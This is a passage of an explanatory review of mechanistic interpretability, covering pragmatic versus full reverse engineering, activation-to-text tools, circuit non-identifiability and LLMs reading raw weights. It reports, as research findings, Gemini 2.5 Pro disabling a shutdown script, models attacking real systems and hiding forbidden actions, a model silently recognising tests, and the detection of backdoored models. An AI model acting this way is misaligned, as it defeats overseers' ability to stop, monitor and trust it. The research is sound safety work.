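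DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from this. The team learned more once it used the autoencoders for specific tasks. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

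The team gives several reasons for thinking near-complete reverse engineering is still far off. The error that sparse autoencoders leave shows no sign of disappearing. Networks, like brains, often compensate for lesions. Models now produce long written reasoning and use other software as they work, so a complete explanation would have to cover far more than one pass through the network.

The team sometimes found that it did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

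These cases show that partial understanding can be useful. They are weaker evidence that fuller understanding is impossible, and the team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that some legible structure explains the main features of a network's behaviour, while a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects its performance. If they are right, the value of complete reverse engineering depends on whether the tail could contain anything dangerous.

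They answer "Maybe?" to the charge that they are giving up. They concede that they have abandoned complete reverse engineering, but say they have kept their larger goal. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, the team turned to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

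Lindsey's reasons concern what current models do more than the failure of earlier methods. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, which may become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, a natural question for people who study its activations.

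Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

DeepMind's announcement was mostly about how to choose and judge research, and Anthropic's was mostly about which problems have become urgent. Both teams still study the insides of models, but neither now treats a full explanation of the network as its main goal.

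### Activations translated into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, the most direct way to turn activations into text. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation, here a list of numbers from partway through the model, into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the list. The researchers train the two copies together and reward them when the reconstructed list is close to the original.

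The descriptions are ordinary prose, whereas somebody has to label a sparse autoencoder's components. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The descriptions mentioned, for example, a user's likely occupation when the conversation gave clues to it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

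The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A vague or mistaken phrase could survive if it helps the second copy rebuild the numbers, or if it makes little difference to them. Both copies start out as language models, which are good at writing plausible explanations, and Claude's account of its addition was plausible too. Unlike an ordinary answer, a description can be checked by reconstruction, since one that leaves out a lot should give a poor copy of the activation. But this checks the description as a whole, not each statement in it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the turn away from mechanisms, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

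Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is easier to trace. It averages measurements of how small changes to a layer's activations affect later activations, and uses the result to read out the concepts that the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. This version is still a single table of weights for each layer, so an analyst can calculate which part of an activation produced a particular word, although the word may be a poor summary.

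Even perfectly accurate translations of this kind probably would not count as reverse engineering, because they do not give a mechanism. A translation of Claude's activations just before it answers 36 + 59 might correctly describe the sum as near 92 and ending in 5, but it would not show which features produced these two facts or how they combine to give 95. Similarly, someone with a perfect readout of the 6502's registers would know every number in them but not that the chip contains an adder.

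A readout can still contribute to reverse engineering, since one step is describing what the parts represent. A series of accurate readouts from successive layers might suggest a mechanism that researchers could test by intervening. For many safety questions, a readout's content may also be enough. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recognised a test, for example, may not need to know how it did so. But without a mechanism, the investigator has less to check the readout against.

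### The case for carrying on

A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's full state as it runs, often finds several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI may differ greatly from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why a fix works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

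Gao thinks the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences about who gave something to whom, and their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models to have simpler circuits. Gao expects the technique can be extended to existing models, which would be a much better test of whether it helps with reverse engineering.

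Gao says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures, and he takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. A zero may also reflect a limitation of the measure, as it did when Wu and colleagues' proofs gave no credit to a largely correct explanation of shuffling networks.

According to one reply to Gao, full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not solve the problem, since a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. On this view, anyone who settles for good but incomplete evidence is already doing something close to pragmatic interpretability. This is a strong argument against expecting certainty, but it is compatible with Gao's narrower claim that a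 better account of the mechanism would make failures easier to predict.

Another commenter worries that if developers keep changing a model until a signal from inside it looks good, they may end up with a model whose problems the signal misses. Understanding the cause of a problem would let them correct it directly, and might also be less likely to mislead them.

On the Alignment Forum, a critic of DeepMind's post doubted that researchers can choose important work by its expected usefulness, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Someone else replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues partly agree with the critic. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, but think too many already prefer to work that way.

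If Cammarata is right that neurons are already legible, the ambitious programme may be more practical than it seemed in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues note that their tracing method also works with a model's own neurons instead of the transcoder's features, which would remove one source of error. Neurons may be useful for the pragmatic programme too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

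## What full access to a network gives, and what it leaves out

Researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about complete reverse engineering, but they all work with models they can read, run and alter as they like. No biologist has had this much access to an animal. The table compares the situations of the two fields.

| | Biologist | Researcher with full access to a network |
|---|---|---|
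| Wiring | Slow to map, and the maps lack signs and strengths | Every weight, with its sign and size |
| Activity | Usually a small sample of neurons | Every unit, on any number of inputs |
| Intervention | Chosen neurons, often with side effects | Any unit or weight, set to an exact value |
| Copies | Similar animals, never identical ones | As many identical copies as needed |
| Noise | Responses vary between trials | The same input gives the same result |
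| Experience | Mostly unrecorded | All the training data, if the developer kept it |
| Earlier stages | Younger animals, but no saved copies | Copies saved during training |

### Which obstacles disappear

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a large brain at once. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) noted that the number they could record was doubling about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would be more than a century before they could record a whole mammalian circuit of a million to a billion neurons. Gao and Ganguli did not think neuroscientists had to wait that long, because when a monkey only reaches in eight directions, its neurons can produce only a limited variety of patterns, and a fairly small sample of neurons reveals most of them. Recording more neurons during the same simple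 task would add little, so Gao and Ganguli recommended more complex tasks. The same advice applies to studying artificial networks, since recording every unit is of little use if the inputs are too narrow.

Experiments on a network have almost no noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable. A language model's output is usually partly random, but a researcher can use the same random numbers in every run. The worm's neurons responded differently from trial to trial, but a unit in a network responds differently only if the input or the network has changed.

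Researchers can also observe how a network learns. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers can record every weight at every training step, along with the error and the resulting adjustment. Biologists do not have a complete account of how experience changes the connections in a brain, or a record of everything an animal has seen.

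Other obstacles remain, including backup pathways, units with several jobs and the vast number of possible inputs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so only the developer has most of this access. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra on a newly trained base model or trained an older one further. The researchers could not see how OpenAI trains its models, so they sent twelve short texts to several of them and compared the token counts. The counts were identical for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. New base models often divide text into tokens differently, so the identical counts suggest, but do not prove, that OpenAI trained an older model further. In some ways the researchers had less to work with than someone studying a worm, who can at least record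 its neurons.

Some developers, such as the makers of the Qwen models, publish their weights. An outsider can then read and alter the network, but may still lack its training data and the copies saved during training.

### Complete data without an explanation

Gao and Ganguli also asked what neuroscientists would do if they could measure every connection, every neuron's activity and every change caused by learning. They pointed out that researchers studying artificial networks were already in this position. These researchers knew the connections, the training rule and everything the network had encountered, and they could run almost any experiment, but they still could not explain how the networks worked.

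Gao and Ganguli took their standard for an explanation from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. The explanation of the small absolute-value network meets this standard. Anyone who knows that the network computes absolute value can tell, without running it, that its output is never negative and is the same for 7 and −7. The scoring formula for modular addition also meets the standard, because it shows that adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves every score unchanged. A perfect simulation does not meet the standard if running it is the only way to find out what the system will do.

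Their example showed that complete data do not automatically lead to an explanation. It was weaker evidence that an explanation needs more than the data, because in 2015 few people had tried to trace the computations inside a large trained network. Researchers have since explained parts of several networks, and each time they had to form a hypothesis about the mechanism as well as look at the weights.

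### When the rules are too long to learn

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand something only if they can describe it compactly. They also argued that some abilities may have no compact description, so explanations of them might never come.

Their simplest example is tic-tac-toe. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books about the game, but any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. A network that plays Go well has to contain much of this extra knowledge.

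Much of what people know about the world can't be worked out from a principle. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers had not readily been able to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even the compressed networks were not readable.

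The instructions for training such a network are much shorter. Fewer than 100 lines of code specify how the units are arranged, how to measure error and how to adjust the weights. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, for now at least, people understand networks best through these instructions. They advised neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work before trying to explain how it works.

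This argument seems right about what a network stores but less convincing about how it uses what it stores. Nobody can summarise all the definitions in a dictionary, but a short explanation of alphabetical order can show how to find a word. A network might likewise store a million unrelated facts and use the same few steps to retrieve them all. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, described the role of Claude's memorised addition table without listing its entries.

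The training instructions also don't specify many features of the resulting network, such as which frequencies a modular-addition network will use. Someone who knew how Anthropic trained Claude would still have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it chooses a rhyme in advance. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. They suggest testing such a language by whether people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

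### Reasons to expect shorter explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks generalise, meaning they give good answers to inputs they were not trained on. A network can do this only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and anything regular can be described more briefly than by listing every case. A network that generalises should therefore contain structure that an explanation can use. The modular-addition network is an example, because it uses a general method.

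People can't always understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no clearer. A network might also rely on what they call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but which no person could grasp even with help. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that people could understand everything important about how such a network behaves (the strong form), or most of it (the weak form).

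They say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They present it as something the field needs, because if even the weak form is false, much of the effort to explain networks will fail. They also leave later researchers to define an important term, the class of minds that can understand one another. So the conjecture states what someone optimistic about explaining networks has to believe, and the evidence for it has to come from particular cases.

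Simon and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. They think a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is beginning to emerge. Lillicrap and Kording said that people undeniably understand the code that trains a network. Simon and colleagues agree that everything in the code is explicit, but say nobody has a unified account of why it works so well. Developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

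They see several signs of progress. Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified cases, such as networks whose units only add up their inputs. Other calculations become manageable when researchers treat a layer as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many particles. Researchers have also found simple laws that describe real networks, including scaling laws, which predict how error falls as networks and datasets grow.

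Learning mechanics mostly concerns averages and other broad measurements, as the physics of gases does. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against this comparison for brains, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and neurons are not. Their warning is a good reason to doubt that a few averages could replace a working brain or network. Simon and colleagues have the more modest aim of predicting things such as how well a network will perform and the general form of its internal representations.

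Some researchers describe interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics, and expect each to help the other. For example, a theory of training might explain why networks so often represent numbers as waves, which would help researchers know what to look for. It would probably not identify which units represent numbers this way in a particular network.

### One behaviour, many explanations

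Even when a short explanation exists, the evidence may not single it out. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data leave only one possible set of values for its parameters. Neural networks fail this test in a simple way. Take a unit that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the rest on through a second weight *v*:

output = *v* × max(0, *w·x*)

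With *w* = 2, *v* = 3 and *x* = 4, the activation is 8 and the output is 24. Multiplying the input weight by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 gives *w* = 20 and *v* = 0.3. The activation rises to 80, but the output is still 80 × 0.3 = 24. The output also stays the same for every other *x*, because multiplying a number by 10 never changes its sign.

Only someone who can look inside the network could tell these two units apart. The difference matters little, because both do the same calculation on different scales, like a length given in centimetres or in millimetres. So a large weight or activation does not by itself mean that a unit is important.

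In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem, which remains even when researchers know every weight. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output, small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone.

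Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. They then asked which logic gate each unit in a circuit might represent. A hypothetical unit that adds the two inputs shows why several gates can fit the same unit.

| Inputs | Activation | Read as 1 if above 0.5 | Read as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
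| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate (1 if either input is 1) with the lower threshold and an AND gate (1 only if both inputs are 1) with the higher one. Both interpretations fit all the activations. The number of possible combinations multiplies across units, and Méloux and colleagues counted 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

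They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. Both algorithms perfectly passed swap tests like those in *InterpBench*, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network. An explanation can therefore pass every swap test without being the only one that does.

The numbers grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates and varied the number of units in each of the two layers.

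| Search method | Median explanations, 2 units per layer | Median explanations, 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | 8 | 3,700 |

The first method never found exactly one interpretation of a network, and choosing the simplest circuit did not solve the problem. But the number of explanations fell as networks were trained on more gates at once, up to about four. This is some reason to hope that networks with many tasks have fewer competing explanations, although Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

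How much this matters depends on whether the explanations conflict. In the made-up example, the unit is better described as counting how many inputs are on, which explains why it can look like either gate. The dispute over networks that learned to combine shuffles ended similarly, when a third account covered both earlier ones. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has one ideal explanation, which follows its internal steps, but they add that the best account for a person to use depends on how much precision they need.

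### How long a search can take

The XOR network has 18 connections, which form 2^18 = 262,144 possible subsets. With five units in each of its two middle layers, it would have 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subsets. Méloux and colleagues could not check this many, so for the larger networks they considered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the parts, which makes their counts for these networks too low.

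Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham used complexity theory to study how hard it is to search a network for circuits. Listing every circuit in a complex network is intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the network's size that faster computers hardly help. Researchers who study large models instead estimate the importance of one component at a time, so they may miss components that matter only in combination.

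Checking a single circuit can be hard too. Units can act as logic gates, so a network can represent any logical formula. Proving that a circuit matches the whole network on every input can therefore amount to deciding whether any input makes a given formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method is fast for every formula.

Results like these describe the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much easier. For example, the programs that find adders and counters in a chip's netlist rely on satisfiability solvers, and they often succeed because the chip's regular, repeated parts quickly rule out most possibilities. The worst-case results do not show whether trained networks are regular enough for something similar to work. Wu and colleagues' proofs about shuffling networks are an encouraging but very small example. Researchers can also ask for less, such as a reasonably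 small circuit that works on most inputs.

### Weights as plain text

A language model can read far more numbers than a person would, so it might learn more from raw weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, with no tools, and it correctly identified the network's game as *Breakout*. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra identified all four game-playing networks it was given, without a list of games to choose from.

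Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. This control, like the random networks used to test other methods, shows that the models were using information in how the weights were arranged.

Most of the information was in the first layer. Each game took place on a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt identified which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If an object never appeared in some square during training, the weights for that square stayed small. The first layer therefore contains a rough picture of where things happen, and people too can see the paddle from *Breakout* in a heat map of the weights.

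To test whether Astra could read more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. On a version of *Whac-A-Mole*, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. The player had to stand still to hit one. In another game, the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra described the layout well but did not detect that the ship was firing. In one of three runs on a shooting game, it correctly inferred from the player never leaving the middle row that "up" and "down" must fire shots.

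They also tested whether Astra could find a small language model that they had poisoned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra chose the poisoned model over a clean one in all 10 runs when they had poisoned it throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had poisoned it at the end, which could easily be luck. Astra never identified the keyword or its effect.

Networks that Astra had written itself were much easier to read. Astra can choose the weights of a *Breakout* network without any training, and one such network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each turned this network into an ordinary program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was already structured like a program, with a few units tracking the ball and others moving the paddle. A network trained on the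 same game uses nearly all its weights, and no one has shown that it contains such a simple plan.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a harder task, with about 125,000 weights from networks that classify images, again as text and without tools. Claude was good at local arithmetic. In one network, some stored values had started at 1 and shrunk by about a tenth with each training step. Claude correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps, because the values were now near 0.9³, or 0.73.

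Claude was much worse at working out what the outputs meant. One network used CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, listed in a standard order. Claude named the set and its classes correctly. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found that these four belonged together, but it assumed the standard order and called them animals. It also examined a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

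Most of these tests were run only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate the network's output for a particular image, which would have tested more directly whether it could trace the weights. But the mistakes illustrate a limit of having only the weights, which specify what a network does with numbers but not what the numbers stand for. Learning that also requires the images or some other link to the world.

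Tools help with the calculation but do not supply this link. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra tasks that included repairing, merging and explaining small networks. They let it write programs to analyse the weights and run each network up to 50 times.

| What determines the right answer | Passed |
|---|---|
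| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks with trained weights. The benchmark's builders made tasks harder until Astra began to struggle, so the overall pass rate is a poor guide to what is typical. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the worst tasks. The contrast between the rows is more informative than the pass rate, because it suggests that an analyst with the weights and good tools may still go wrong without the data.

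### From an observation to a mechanism

Neuroscientists have spent decades learning what they can infer from a recording or a lesion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who study neural networks keep running into the same problems of inference. It proposes five principles and also warns that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

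Their first principle is that researchers should treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. For example, scientists studying the front part of the brain could still read information about a task from a group of neurons after excluding those that responded selectively to it. They would have missed this if they had looked only at selective neurons. Cammarata's dispute with supporters of sparse autoencoders is also about what to study.

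The next principle is that a system can contain information it does not use. Scientists can tell from activity in many visual areas what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of these areas predicts how the person will classify it. Similarly, language models contain grammatical information that they do not need for their task.

An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When scientists suddenly silence a certain area of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the area permanently, its singing recovers. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other circuits, which makes the area look more important than it is. In language models the error can go the other way, because later parts of the model may compensate when a researcher removes an attention head, making the head look less important than it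 is. Full access makes such experiments more precise, but the results still depend on how the rest of the system reacts.

Another principle is to find out how the parts depend on one another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, mice had to wait before making a movement, and neurons on both sides of the brain showed which movement was coming. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. So either side could keep the plan and restore it in the other, which no single lesion would have shown.

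The last principle is to look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and then reconsider what to study. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different sets of features that cover much the same range of activity. That range may be a better thing to explain than any one feature. Looking for what is shared is also a sensible response to the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, since whatever those explanations have in common is less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice.

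Hu and colleagues did not test any of this in new experiments, and their principles are better for judging an explanation than for finding one. The mouse experiment was decisive because the scientists already had rival explanations that predicted different results. A researcher with full access to a network can run a test like this in minutes, but still has to think of the rival explanations.
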